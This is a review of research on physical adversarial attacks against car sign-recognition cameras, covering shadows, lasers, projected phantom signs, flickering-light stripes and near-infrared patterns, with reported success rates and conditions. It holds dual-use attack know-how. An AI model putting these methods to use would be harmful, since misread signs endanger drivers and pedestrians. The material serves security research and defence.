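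Shadows also avoid the projector's main weakness, because they block sunlight instead of adding light to it. On a fairly bright surface, cutting lightness to 43% removes about 85% of the light, so the lit part is six or seven times as bright as the shaded part. SLAP's projector achieved a similar contrast only when the ambient light was between 120 and 180 lux. A flat mirror can at most roughly double the light on a sunlit sign, for a contrast of about 2, which is still far more than the 1.04 calculated for SLAP's projector in the sun. The mirror could produce a higher contrast on a sign in the shade.

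A shadow needs one strong light source, however, so it becomes faint under cloud or where several lamps light the sign. When Zhong and colleagues simulated weak shadows that left the shaded area with 70% of its lightness, the attack's success rate fell to 73% on LISA-CNN and 67% on GTSRB-CNN. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect reflected-light attacks to fail in fog and rain.

### Does the light need to be searched for at all?

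Duan and colleagues came closest to testing whether any light would do. They added the same simulated beam to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without adjusting it for any of them. ResNet-50 misclassified 34% to 59% of them, depending on the beam's colour. In another test, a beam one pixel wide still had a success rate of 30.8%.

These figures overstate what an arbitrary beam can do. The team chose the angle, position and width because they had worked well in earlier experiments, and beams through the centre of the picture were more effective than others. The team may also have included photographs that ResNet-50 already got wrong without the beam, which would be about 22% of a random sample. Still, a fixed beam probably fools this classifier fairly often, and searching for a separate beam for each photograph accounts for much of the remaining success.

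The shadow and reflected-light studies report no such control on signs. In simulation, Zhong and colleagues needed an average of 27 tries to fool LISA-CNN with the darkest shadows and 91 with shadows of typical darkness. A search of 27 tries is not much better than trying shadows at random, so many ordinary dark shadows might fool this network too.

These results are compatible with OPAD's controls, because uniform grey light brightens the whole sign and leaves its outline and lettering intact, whereas a beam adds a bright new shape. Duan and colleagues found that this shape often resembles something the classifier was trained to recognise. The classifier labelled a king snake with a yellow beam across it as "corn", and beams of various colours made labels such as "candle", "spotlight" and "volcano" more common.

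*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that light attacks have mainly targeted convolutional networks, an older type of model. It applies simple coloured lighting to newer models that process both pictures and text.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The three searches lower the confidence in the correct label and accept whatever label replaces it. Gnanasambandam and colleagues criticize the laser attack for this and for placing practically no limit on how much the picture changes.

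To gain more control, Zhong and colleagues first searched for a shadow that caused any wrong answer, then for one that made the network more confident in that answer. This explains why almost all the outdoor frames gave "speed limit 35". A system that took the most common label over many frames would have made the same mistake. But the attacker still could not choose the wrong label in advance because, the team concluded, a shadow can change the picture in too few ways. In the stairwell, the "speed limit 45" sign became "signal ahead" in 76% of frames.

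The wrong answer can also change as the sun moves. In one simulation, a fixed object cast a shadow on a German sign for 30 km/h. The network read the sign as 80 for about two minutes, as 20 for the next 45 seconds, and then correctly again. Across the eight simulated signs, the errors lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

OPAD can aim for a chosen label, but it failed in more than half of the attacks on household objects. Some label changes are also harder than others. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested computed infrared patterns, and the hardest change was making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two signs look so different.

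### Projected fake signs

If an attacker projects a picture of a speed-limit sign onto a wall, a car's camera system may read the number correctly but mistake the picture for a real sign. This appearing attack is not an adversarial example, because a person would read the same number. It requires no gradient, search or knowledge of the model.

A group at Ben-Gurion University calls these images phantoms. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) tested them on the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera system that warns the driver but does not control the car. The researchers drove a car fitted with the system through a town and projected a fake sign from a drone. The system's display showed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30 km/h.

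In further tests with a white screen, the system recognised projected signs from about 5 to 16 metres away, whatever their colour. It ignored signs with the wrong outline, such as a star or a triangle. It could read a sign shown for a tenth of a second. It displayed some impossible speed limits as similar real ones, such as 88 as 80, but ignored others, such as 27. The attack worked at every hour of the day, though most often in the evening and at night. Projected images show up easily on a white screen, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a dark wall in daylight.

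The same four researchers and two others then tested a car that could act on what it detected. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used a Tesla Model X as well as the Mobileye system. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour. In another test, they showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital screen, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. The first version of the paper, from January 2020, also reports that a phantom made a car steer towards oncoming traffic.

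The Tesla reacted even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car is designed to brake when in doubt. They informed both companies and argued that phantoms are not ordinary software bugs, because the models had never learned to tell real objects from pictures of them.

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a printed advertisement could exploit the same weakness without a projector. The researchers first confirmed that the Mobileye system accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. They then changed one winning number in a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and attached the advertisement to the back of a car. The system reported a limit of 30 km/h. It also reported 50, a number in the original advertisement, so that error did not require an attacker.

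In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research cars, which steered well off course. The cars drove at walking pace and relied on a single camera with no special defences. The experiment confirms that a simple vision system can follow projected markings, but it does not show how current commercial cars would react.

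Phantoms largely avoid the problem of transfer because they exploit the ability to read signs, which every sign-recognition system needs. Adversarial patterns exploit the details of one model. The printed ones that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars rarely worked, although their average success rate in the original papers was 51.6%.

### What a computed pattern adds

A phantom lets the attacker choose which sign the model reports, but it does not replace the real sign. Projecting a picture of a speed-limit sign directly onto a stop sign would not work well, because the projector cannot make red paint look white and the real lettering would show through. To make a classifier read that stop sign as a particular speed limit, the attacker needs a computed pattern.

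Computing the pattern can also make the change to the picture smaller. OPAD's stop-sign patterns changed the recorded colours only slightly on average, whereas a shadow or laser beam changes part of the sign much more. However, people see shadows on signs every day, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a large natural-looking change attracts less attention than a small artificial one. This is plausible, but they report no test with human observers.

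A computed pattern requires the attacker to calibrate the projector for each object, compute gradients on a known model and keep the light and camera close to the calibrated conditions. Simple light needs less preparation, although the searches still assume that the attacker can see the classifier's confidences, which a commercial car does not display. Simple light may also depend less on the exact model. Wang, Yao and colleagues designed their reflected light for ResNet-50, but in the physical tests it had the same success rate on two other networks. The networks were all trained on ImageNet, and the test used only six printed pictures, so this is weak evidence about cars.

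An attacker who only wants a classifier to misread a sign may do as well with a shadow as with a projector, and better in sunlight. Computing a pattern is worth the extra work mainly when the attacker wants the classifier to give one particular wrong answer for a real sign.

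## Can flickering light fool the camera while people see nothing odd?

Anyone near the sign can see a projected pattern, a shadow or a laser beam, but a flickering lamp can hide its pattern from people. Above about 50 to 90 flashes per second, people see only the light's average colour and brightness. Many cameras collect light differently from the eye and may record the same light as coloured stripes.

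### From flicker to stripes

A camera with a rolling shutter exposes a picture row by row, usually from top to bottom, while some other cameras expose the whole picture at once. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that rolling shutters offer a good balance of cost and image quality, and that Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu both use them in their cars.

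Suppose a lamp shines red for a moment and then blue. The rows that the camera exposes during the red flash look redder, and the next rows look bluer. The stripes are always horizontal and cross the whole lit area, because every point in a row shares the same exposure. For each colour, the reading at column u and row v is:

I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_lamp(u, v) · g(v)

g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, from t = vr to t = vr + T

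I_amb is the reading under ambient light alone, and I_lamp is what the lamp would add at steady full power. The lamp's signal f(t) varies between 0 and 1. Row v's exposure starts at time vr and lasts for time T, where r is the delay between rows. g(v) is the average of f(t) over that exposure.

The attacker's light adds to the ambient light, as in OPAD's formula. But a projector can set three colour values at every point, while a flickering lamp can set only three for each image row.

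### How many stripes fit on a sign

GhostStripe, an attack by Guo and colleagues, targets the camera that Baidu recommends for Apollo, its self-driving platform. The camera begins exposing each row 30 microseconds after the previous one. With a 1-millisecond exposure, each row averages the lamp's signal over about 33 of these intervals, which softens the edges of the stripes.

If the lamp is on for 1 millisecond and off for the next, some rows receive light throughout their exposure and others receive none, so the lamp's contribution varies between 100% and 0%. If the lamp switches every 0.4 milliseconds instead, every row receives between 0.4 and 0.6 milliseconds of light. The contribution varies only between 40% and 60%, and the stripes are faint. Each stripe has to be about 33 rows high to reach full strength.

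The number of rows that the sign covers depends on its distance, d:

N = (F · H / d) × (R / h)

The camera has a focal length F of 12 mm and R = 1,088 rows on a sensor h = 3.26 mm high. For a sign with an assumed height H of 75 cm, the formula gives these figures:

| Distance | Rows on the sign | Stripes at 1/1000 s | Stripes at 1/500 s | Stripes at 1/250 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 300 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
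| 17.5 m | 172 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 25 m | 120 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 m | 94 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The last three columns show how many full-strength stripes fit on the sign at each exposure time. Finer stripes are possible, but they are weaker.

Guo and colleagues used a one-tenth scale model of a road to measure how exposure time affects the attack. At exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, the targeted attack worked well over the whole range of distances. At 1/500 it worked well only when the camera was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it failed at every distance. Judging by the table, the attack needs room for roughly two or three full stripes.

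A wide-angle lens also limits the attack, because it makes the sign smaller in the picture. In tests of a second camera with four lenses, the attack worked less well as the focal length decreased.

### The first demonstration

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to turn this effect into an adversarial example. They lit a coffee mug with flickering LEDs, photographed it with a phone, and classified the photographs with ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. Under the same conditions without the attack signal, the classifier recognised the mug in every photograph.

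At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume", the wrong label the attack was meant to produce, in 84% of 167 photographs from various viewpoints. At 1/750 of a second, with a signal computed for that exposure, it did so in 72% of 194 photographs. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

Like the other searches for robust patterns, this search averages the loss over simulated viewpoints and colour errors. It also averages over the starting point of the lamp's signal, because the attacker does not know when the camera will take the picture, so the stripes may appear at any height. However, the search needs no limit on how much the recorded picture changes, because people do not see the stripes.

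The attacker still can't choose just any wrong label. Sayles and colleagues found that randomly chosen targets did not work, so they first ran an untargeted search and picked from the labels it favoured, leaving out any close in meaning to the correct one. The table shows the three best targets for each object in simulation.

| Object | Chosen wrong labels and success rates |
|---|---|
| Coffee mug | perfume 99%, candle 98%, ping-pong ball 79% |
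| Street sign | monitor 99%, park bench 99%, lipstick 84% |
| Soccer ball | pinwheel 96%, goblet 78%, helmet 66% |
| Rifle | bow 76%, tripod 65%, binoculars 35% |
| Teddy bear | tennis ball 92%, acorn 75%, eraser 47% |

In the street-sign result, the model did not mistake one traffic sign for another. The team expected attackers to use the method in low light or under controlled indoor lighting, for instance against a smart doorbell. The researchers could not find one signal that worked across widely different light levels, so they computed a separate signal for each level.

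### Keeping the stripes still

Misreading a sign in one image matters less on a road, where a car's camera records the same sign in many frames and its software may reject a label that keeps changing. Guo and colleagues therefore wanted to produce the same wrong label in consecutive frames.

The first obstacle is that the stripes drift. The lamp repeats its signal, and the camera takes frames at regular intervals. If the two periods differ, each frame begins at a different point in the signal. A mismatch of 0.3 milliseconds would move the stripes 10 rows per frame. At 30 frames per second, that is 300 rows per second, the full height of the sign in the image at 10 metres. Matching the lamp's repetition rate to the camera's frame rate stops the drift.

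The sign also grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches. At 32 metres, this camera scans the sign in about 3 milliseconds, but at 10 metres it takes 9. GhostStripe tracks the car from the roadside and stretches the signal to match.

Even when the stripes stay still, the attacker does not know how high on the sign they will appear. The untargeted version of GhostStripe uses a signal computed to work at any height. The wrong label can change with the height, so the attacker cannot choose it. The targeted version controls the height by detecting when each camera frame begins, but the attacker must first attach a sensor to the victim's car.

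Both versions need the camera's specifications and frame rate. The attacker also needs a copy of the classifier, because even the black-box search has to query it. GhostStripe can attack only one car at a time.

### Results from a moving car

The team drove a real car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, with the camera behind the windscreen, and took measurements from 32 metres down to 10. A small eight-layer classifier trained on GTSRB read the sign correctly in all the test footage recorded without an attack.

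The table's middle column shows the share of frames the classifier mislabeled. The last column shows the share given the attacker's chosen label in targeted attacks, or the most common wrong label in the others.

| Light on the sign | Any wrong label | Chosen or most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Computed stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
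| Untargeted GhostStripe, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Untargeted GhostStripe, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| Targeted GhostStripe without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Targeted GhostStripe, white-box | at least 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Targeted GhostStripe, black-box | at least 89.5% | 82.4% |

The figures are averages over several drives, except the 89.5%, which is the lowest result of any drive with the targeted version. The rates of "up to 94%" and 97% in the paper's summary come from the best drives.

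Random stripes had almost no effect, so this attack needed the computed signal. For the shadow and laser attacks, a shape chosen with little searching may often be enough. The attack in the second row and the two untargeted attacks rely on the same kind of signal, so the difference in their results shows the value of timing.

The results varied a lot between drives. The untargeted white-box attack had a median of 96.8% but an average of 81.5%, so it must have done badly on a few drives.

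The attack also worked better at close range. When the sign first came fully into view, the targeted attack produced a wrong label in 77.6% of frames but the attacker's chosen label in only 46.7%. Within 25 metres, those figures rose above 97% and 80%. These results cover more of the approach than SLAP's road test did, but the attack was weakest at about the distance where a car at 50 km/h would have to start braking. Guo and colleagues also drove at 20 and 30 km/h and found no clear effect of speed.

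### From a stop sign to a speed limit

In the moving tests, the chosen wrong label was "priority road", a sign that gives the driver the right of way. The figures for speed limits come from the same outdoor site, but with the camera stationary 16 metres from the stop sign. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, also tests a second, ResNet-based classifier on the scale model. The table shows the share of frames given the chosen label.

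| Chosen label for the stop sign | First classifier, white-box | First classifier, black-box | Second classifier, white-box | Second classifier, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 km/h | 70.6% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 99.1% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 36.9% |
| Speed limit 80 km/h | 100% | 99.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Priority road | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 0% |

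These rates are high for a change that the earlier infrared study found hardest to produce. The stripes can alter the recorded colours across the whole sign, and the attacker does not have to keep them faint. But for the first classifier, the table omits every label for which the white-box attack succeeded in 60% of frames or fewer.

The attack's success also depended on the type of sign. The untargeted attack made the first classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames in the white-box test and in no frames in the black-box test. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sign's distinctive upside-down triangle, which stripes do not change.

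The team also tested whether the attack transfers to the second classifier. They gave it the pictures from the drives, which they had attacked with signals computed for the first classifier. Both versions of GhostStripe did worse, and the targeted version lost much more of its effect than the other.

The attack barely affected the detector. Its boxes under attack overlapped with its normal boxes by about 94%, and the classifier read the sign correctly when the team applied the same boxes to clean pictures. In a separate simulation, the team computed stripes to hide the sign from the detector YOLOv5s. Hiding the sign was harder than fooling the classifier and required shorter exposures and distances.

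### Why it worked in daytime

The outdoor drives took place between 9 am and 5 pm in partly cloudy weather, but neither version of the study gives the ambient light in lux. On the scale model, the team varied the light from near darkness to about 15,000 lux, and the attack worked less well as the light got brighter. Those light levels do not apply to the road because the scale model used a smaller lamp and a smaller sign.

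A flickering lamp has to compete with daylight just as a projector does, so GhostStripe probably worked in the daytime because its lamp was much stronger. It used a bank of powerful LEDs close to the sign. On a cloudy day of about 7,000 lux, a lamp that added 3,500 lux would raise a reading by 50%, compared with at most 11% for SLAP's projector. The paper does not state how much light the lamp put on the sign. The sign may also have been in the shade. Guo and colleagues advise against direct sunlight, which they put at over 100,000 lux.

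The sign's surface also matters. In a test with a stationary car, a matte stop sign and a reflective one were about equally vulnerable in dimmer light, but in brighter light the attack on the reflective sign weakened more with distance. The main tests apparently used a matte sign, unlike most real signs.

Dim light helps a projector attack but can make a flickering lamp ineffective, because a camera with automatic exposure collects light for longer at dusk, which blurs the stripes. SLAP's phone used a 9-millisecond exposure in its brightest test. With GhostStripe's row timing, even that exposure would average the signal over 300 rows, the whole height of the sign at 10 metres. The flickering attack therefore needs enough ambient light for a short exposure, but not so much that it drowns out the lamp.

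Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras normally use exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, but their source is a general photography guide. Camera designers also have a reason to use longer exposures, because many LEDs flicker and a short exposure can miss the moment when they are lit. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have used longer or multiple exposures to reduce this problem. The attack's chance of working on a commercial car therefore depends on exposure settings that Guo and colleagues did not measure.

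### What a passer-by would see

People should not see the stripes, but they can see the lamp and the brighter sign. A lamp bright enough for the attack to work in daylight might look odd, especially at midday. Guo and colleagues did not ask observers to judge the scene and left this for future research.

Fast flicker can also produce a slower flicker that people can see. If the lamp shone only while the camera was scanning the sign, it would go on and off 30 times a second, which people would notice. GhostStripe avoids this by filling the gaps between scans with more of the same signal.

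Another attack shines a laser directly at the camera. *Rolling Colors* (2022) reports that the resulting stripe caused recognition systems to read a red traffic light as green in up to 30% of attempts, and green as red in up to 86.25%. GhostStripe lights the sign instead, so the attacker does not have to keep a beam on a moving lens.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one picture. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones reveal the dark areas. The merging relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. Domeke and colleagues aimed a pulsed light at the camera so that some exposures received much more of it than others.

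Cameras merge exposures in different ways, so the pulses darkened some pictures and brightened others. In a dim room, with the light two metres away, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured strength. The figure was 33.7% for a Wyze security camera, zero for four other cameras, and 1.0% for a control camera that did not merge exposures.

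The Wyze camera's picture was only slightly darker under pulsed light than with the lamp off. Its typical brightness was 9.0 under pulses, 11.2 without the lamp and 68.2 under steady light, so comparing pulsed light with steady light exaggerates the darkening.

The effect also weakened quickly as ambient light and distance increased. On the iPhone, the pulses typically changed the picture by about 60 brightness levels in darkness, but by only 6 at 27 lux. In the dark, moving the light from 2 to 8 metres away reduced the change from about 61 to 13.

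Domeke and colleagues also tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign never darkened, and in the typical frame it was about twice as bright as normal, with glare around it. The system's display stopped showing a path ahead, but they did not test whether openpilot misread the sign or would have driven differently.

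## Can infrared light change a sign for the camera alone?

People can't see near-infrared light, whereas they can see that a flickering lamp is on even if they can't see its pattern. Three research groups have used near-infrared light to make models misread real signs, even from moving cars. All three attacks need a camera without an infrared filter, and carmakers rarely disclose whether their cameras have one.

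### Why cameras record infrared light

A camera sensor is an array of silicon cells. Light that hits a cell frees electrons, and the camera measures how many. Silicon responds this way to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres (nm), whereas human vision fades out at around 700 nm, so the sensor also picks up near-infrared light.

A cell measures the amount of light but not its wavelength, so manufacturers cover each cell with a red, green or blue filter to get a colour picture. These filters also let some infrared light through, which the camera records as a mixture of red, green and blue. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result is a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange. On one camera in the study, infrared light looked purple in dim surroundings and orange in bright ones.

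Infrared light would spoil ordinary photographs, so most cameras have an extra filter that blocks it. Some carmakers leave the filter out to improve the camera's night vision. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, the filter also adds cost and can make lane markings harder to detect.

Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 200 people for *I Can See the Light* (2021) and found seven who could see light beyond 780 nm, but none who could see it beyond 900 nm. Sato and colleagues mainly used a 780 nm laser, so a few people might notice a faint glow. Their attack also worked at 830 and 980 nm. The other two groups used light between 800 and 900 nm. None of the three groups reports a test with human observers.

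### A laser spot

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser onto a sign to make a round spot. The attacker can choose the spot's position, diameter and strength. Because the sign's surface is slightly rough, the scattered laser light interferes with itself and gives the spot a grainy texture called speckle.

Speckle is hard to calculate, so the team measured it. They photographed a sign with and without the spot, subtracted one picture from the other, and added the difference to clean pictures at other positions, adjusting the colour for each kind of paint. To predict spots of other sizes and strengths, they used a neural network designed for making slow-motion video, because simple averaging would have smoothed away the speckle.

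The program then searched for the spot that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label, averaged over simulated changes in view and brightness. It used the model's confidences but not its weights. The attack is untargeted, and it was hard even to predict which wrong label the model would give. When the team filmed a speed-limit sign from a moving car at night, the model's label matched the one from the simulation in at most 31% of frames.

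Indoors, at 100 lux and with the camera and laser three metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in every test. The signs were a stop sign and an American "speed limit 25" sign, and the models included both classifiers and detectors. Searching for where to aim was essential on the stop sign, where randomly aimed spots never fooled three of the four models and fooled the fourth 20% of the time. On the speed-limit sign, random spots succeeded 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, so for some models almost any spot worked.

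The team also drove a car towards the signs at 5 to 13 km/h, starting 12 metres away. The table shows the range of success rates over three speeds with a camera from Baidu's Apollo platform. The researchers cropped the signs by hand for the classifiers. ARTS is another collection of American signs.

| Sign and training data | Night, 120 lux | Day, 982 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ARTS | 100% | 91–100% |
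| Stop sign, GTSRB | 85–99% | 80–88% |
| Speed limit, ARTS | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit, LISA | 99–100% | 100% |

The daytime test took place in weak light, about a seventh of the 7,000 lux typical of cloudy weather. The team also moved the laser closer to the sign, from 3 metres away to 1.5. They doubt the attack would work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful and dangerous laser.

The stop sign was harder to attack because the speckle stands out less on red paint than on white. In the indoor tests, a spot computed for 100 lux worked much less well on the stop sign above 230 lux, but still worked every time on the speed-limit sign at 300 lux. Spots computed for one stop-sign classifier failed completely on other kinds of network in five of six cases, whereas those for the speed-limit sign always transferred. The detector YOLOv3 missed the stop sign from 6 metres, the distance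 used in the search, but detected it from 4, 5 and 7 metres.

The attack also depends on how far the camera is to the side of the laser. One classifier always misread the stop sign from 3 to 6 metres away when the camera was 1 metre to the side, but never when it was 1.5 metres to the side. Sato and colleagues consider such drops in the attack's success minor because a lane is only 3.0 to 3.6 metres wide. However, a camera in the middle of that lane is 1.5 to 1.8 metres from its edge, and a laser beside the road would be even farther from the camera.

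### A printed pattern

A round spot gives the attacker too few options to control which wrong label the model gives. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a group at Ruhr University Bochum instead shone an infrared lamp through a transparent film printed with dark squares. The squares keep infrared light off parts of the sign, and the rest takes on a false colour in the camera's image.

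The group predicted the effect with a short formula:

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

Here c is one of the camera's three colours, VIS_c is its reading under ordinary light (VIS_r for red), and IR_c is its reading with the infrared lamp on. The factor ρ_c sets the strength of the effect, which falls as the ambient light rises. The group estimated ρ_c from photographs taken at 100 to 6,000 lux.

The formula uses the red reading to estimate how much infrared light the paint reflects, so white and red paint become brighter while black lettering hardly changes. The infrared lamp also raises the green and blue readings on red paint, which a visible-light projector can hardly do.

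To check the formula, the group made GTSRB-IR-100, a set of 100 photographs of signs taken from up to 7 metres away, half of them under extra infrared light. When a computer added the square patterns to these real photographs, the attack always succeeded. With infrared light simulated by the formula, it succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The formula therefore seems to underestimate the attack slightly, although the set is small.

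The search starts with squares in random positions, moves some of them, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to the chosen label. Like the laser search, it needs only the classifier's confidences. The table shows how often, in simulation, the search made a classifier classify a stop sign as a chosen speed limit.

| Ambient light | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 98.5% |
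| 1,000 lux | 73.4% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 97.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 90.7% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 59.3% |

The group tested real signs at about 1,000 lux, with the lamp 2 metres from the sign. For the stationary tests, they made ten patterns for each goal and placed the camera 4 metres down the road, or 7 metres when testing the detector. For the driving tests, they started 30 metres away and measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

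| Goal | Stationary, indoors | Stationary, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign from a detector | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

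These are strong results for a targeted attack. Unlike the targeted version of GhostStripe, the Bochum attack needs no contact with the car. The classifier read the signs correctly under plain infrared light, so the errors came from the pattern.

However, the group tested only one pair of labels for each goal on real signs. The 100% for the stop sign may not hold for every speed limit an attacker might choose, and the simulations suggest that some would be harder to produce. The driving results are also noisy. Causing any wrong label should be easier than causing a chosen one, but it had a lower success rate in most comparisons. The group attributes some of the variation to small differences in the car's path and to testing over several hours.

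Most of these tests used a small general-purpose camera without a filter. Nine out of ten patterns worked on a second camera, of the type used in Apollo. In simulation at 10 lux, patterns computed for one of four classifiers made a different one mislabel the sign 56% to 77% of the time.

### A rotating display

Kühr and colleagues put a small fan with infrared LEDs on its blades directly in front of the sign. In the camera's picture, the LEDs appear as a bright disc or as two opposite slices of a disc.

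The team simulated the attack without needing a formula for the infrared light. They photographed the running display, cut it out of the pictures, and pasted it onto a photograph of the sign at many positions, with random changes in brightness, size and angle. They then placed the real display where the simulation had produced the most wrong labels.

They tested a 30 cm display indoors on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h speed limit sign, filming each for 30 seconds at every distance. The table shows the share of frames that two classifiers trained on GTSRB misread when the display showed a full disc.

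| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off but the fan still turning, both classifiers read every frame correctly. The team then ran the stop-sign videos through ten other models, including two detectors. At 5 metres, the disc fooled each model in at most 9% of frames. At 10 metres it fooled four in at least 90% of frames, and at 15 and 20 metres it fooled eight, although one of the eight also made errors with the LEDs off.

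Unlike GhostStripe, this attack generally works better from farther away, probably because glare from the LEDs hides more of the lettering when the sign is small in the image. A car might therefore read the sign correctly only in the last few metres, too late to stop smoothly.

The attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives. The most common was "no vehicles", a German sign with a blank white disc inside a red border. A stop sign with a bright disc in the middle looks rather similar.

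Careful placement mattered mainly at close range. When the team put the display over the letter "S" instead, the two original classifiers misclassified the sign in at most 5.3% of frames at 5 and 10 metres. But at 20 metres, ResNet-50 misclassified it in every frame and ConvNeXt small in 63%.

In a night test with car headlights on the sign, the correctly placed disc succeeded in 73% to 100% of frames. The team also drove towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h, using a 15 cm display. Over five runs and seven classifiers, the success rate ranged from 23% to 98%.

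### Infrared light and visible projection

The table compares the three infrared attacks with SLAP's visible projector. The light levels are the brightest at which each team reported a success rate on a real sign.

| Attack | Colours | Shapes | Chosen wrong label | Brightest test | What a passer-by could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible projector | many, limited by the paint | any coarse pattern | not tested | 600 lux | coloured light on the sign, and the projector |
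| Infrared laser | set by the camera | one round spot | no | 982 lux | a laser unit up to 25 m from the sign |
| Infrared lamp with film | set by the camera | a grid of squares | yes | about 1,000 lux | a box about 20 cm long, 2 m from the sign |
| Rotating infrared display | set by the camera | a disc or slices | no | not measured; dim light only | a fan at the sign |

Unlike a projector, an infrared source can vary only the amount of light at each point, and the camera determines what colour it appears. Kühr and colleagues found that colour affected the attack when they tested a visible version of their display. Blue, cyan and magenta discs on a stop sign succeeded in every frame from 5 to 20 metres, while red, green and yellow discs failed at 5 metres. Their camera recorded infrared light as magenta, one of the effective colours. The Bochum results show that an attacker can still choose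 the label without controlling the colour if the pattern has enough detail.

The laser has a longer range than a projector because its beam spreads very little. In one test, it fooled a classifier every time from 25 metres, compared with the 13 metres that Martinovic and co-authors calculated for their stronger projector. Beyond 25 metres, the laser's success rate fell to zero.

The light levels in the table are not fully comparable, because lux measures brightness as people perceive it and barely counts infrared light. Sunlight contains a lot of infrared, while LED room lighting contains very little. A camera without an infrared filter would record much more competing light at 1,000 lux of sunlight than at 1,000 lux of LED light, so indoor tests may overstate how well infrared attacks work in daylight.

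Every colour camera has to record visible light, so a projector can affect any of them. An infrared attack has no effect if a filter blocks its light. Unfiltered cameras also differ in how they record infrared light. Sato and colleagues tried four cameras, and the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on each. On two of them, however, at least one classifier never gave the speed-limit sign the same wrong label as in the simulation.

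A driver would probably see nothing unusual on the sign in any of these attacks, apart from the fan. The false colour appears only in the camera's picture, which cars generally don't show to the driver. Someone walking past would be more likely to notice the equipment.

### Which cars lack the filter?

No carmaker appears to have published a list of models whose cameras lack an infrared filter. The best evidence for a named car comes from *I Can See the Light*, which reports that a Tesla Model 3 detected a red traffic light when only an infrared lamp was present. Enough infrared light must therefore have reached the sensor to affect the car's software. The test dates from 2021, so it doesn't show which cameras Tesla uses now.

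It also doesn't show that the car would misread a sign lit by infrared light. The lamp shone directly into the camera, which receives much less light from a reflection. The same researchers reported that cameras did not detect infrared reflections from other objects. Signs reflect light unusually well. Sato and colleagues did record infrared reflections from signs, but not with a Tesla camera.

In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed that another commercially available car, which they did not name, has no filter. The Bochum group lists Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies that use infrared-sensitive cameras, but it relied on other publications for this and did not test any cars. The group informed both companies, as well as Tesla and two sensor manufacturers, but does not report any replies.

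Some cameras made for cars do have the filter. Sato and colleagues removed it from one of their two automotive cameras before testing the attack.

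## Would a car on the road be fooled?

Most of the success rates so far count wrong labels in single frames of video. Such an error is dangerous only if it lasts long enough and gets far enough through the driving system to change how the car moves. The best evidence on commercial cars comes from tests of printed patterns, because nobody appears to have published the same test with light cast on a real sign. Nearly all the printed patterns failed, although two hid a stop sign from one car on every attempt.

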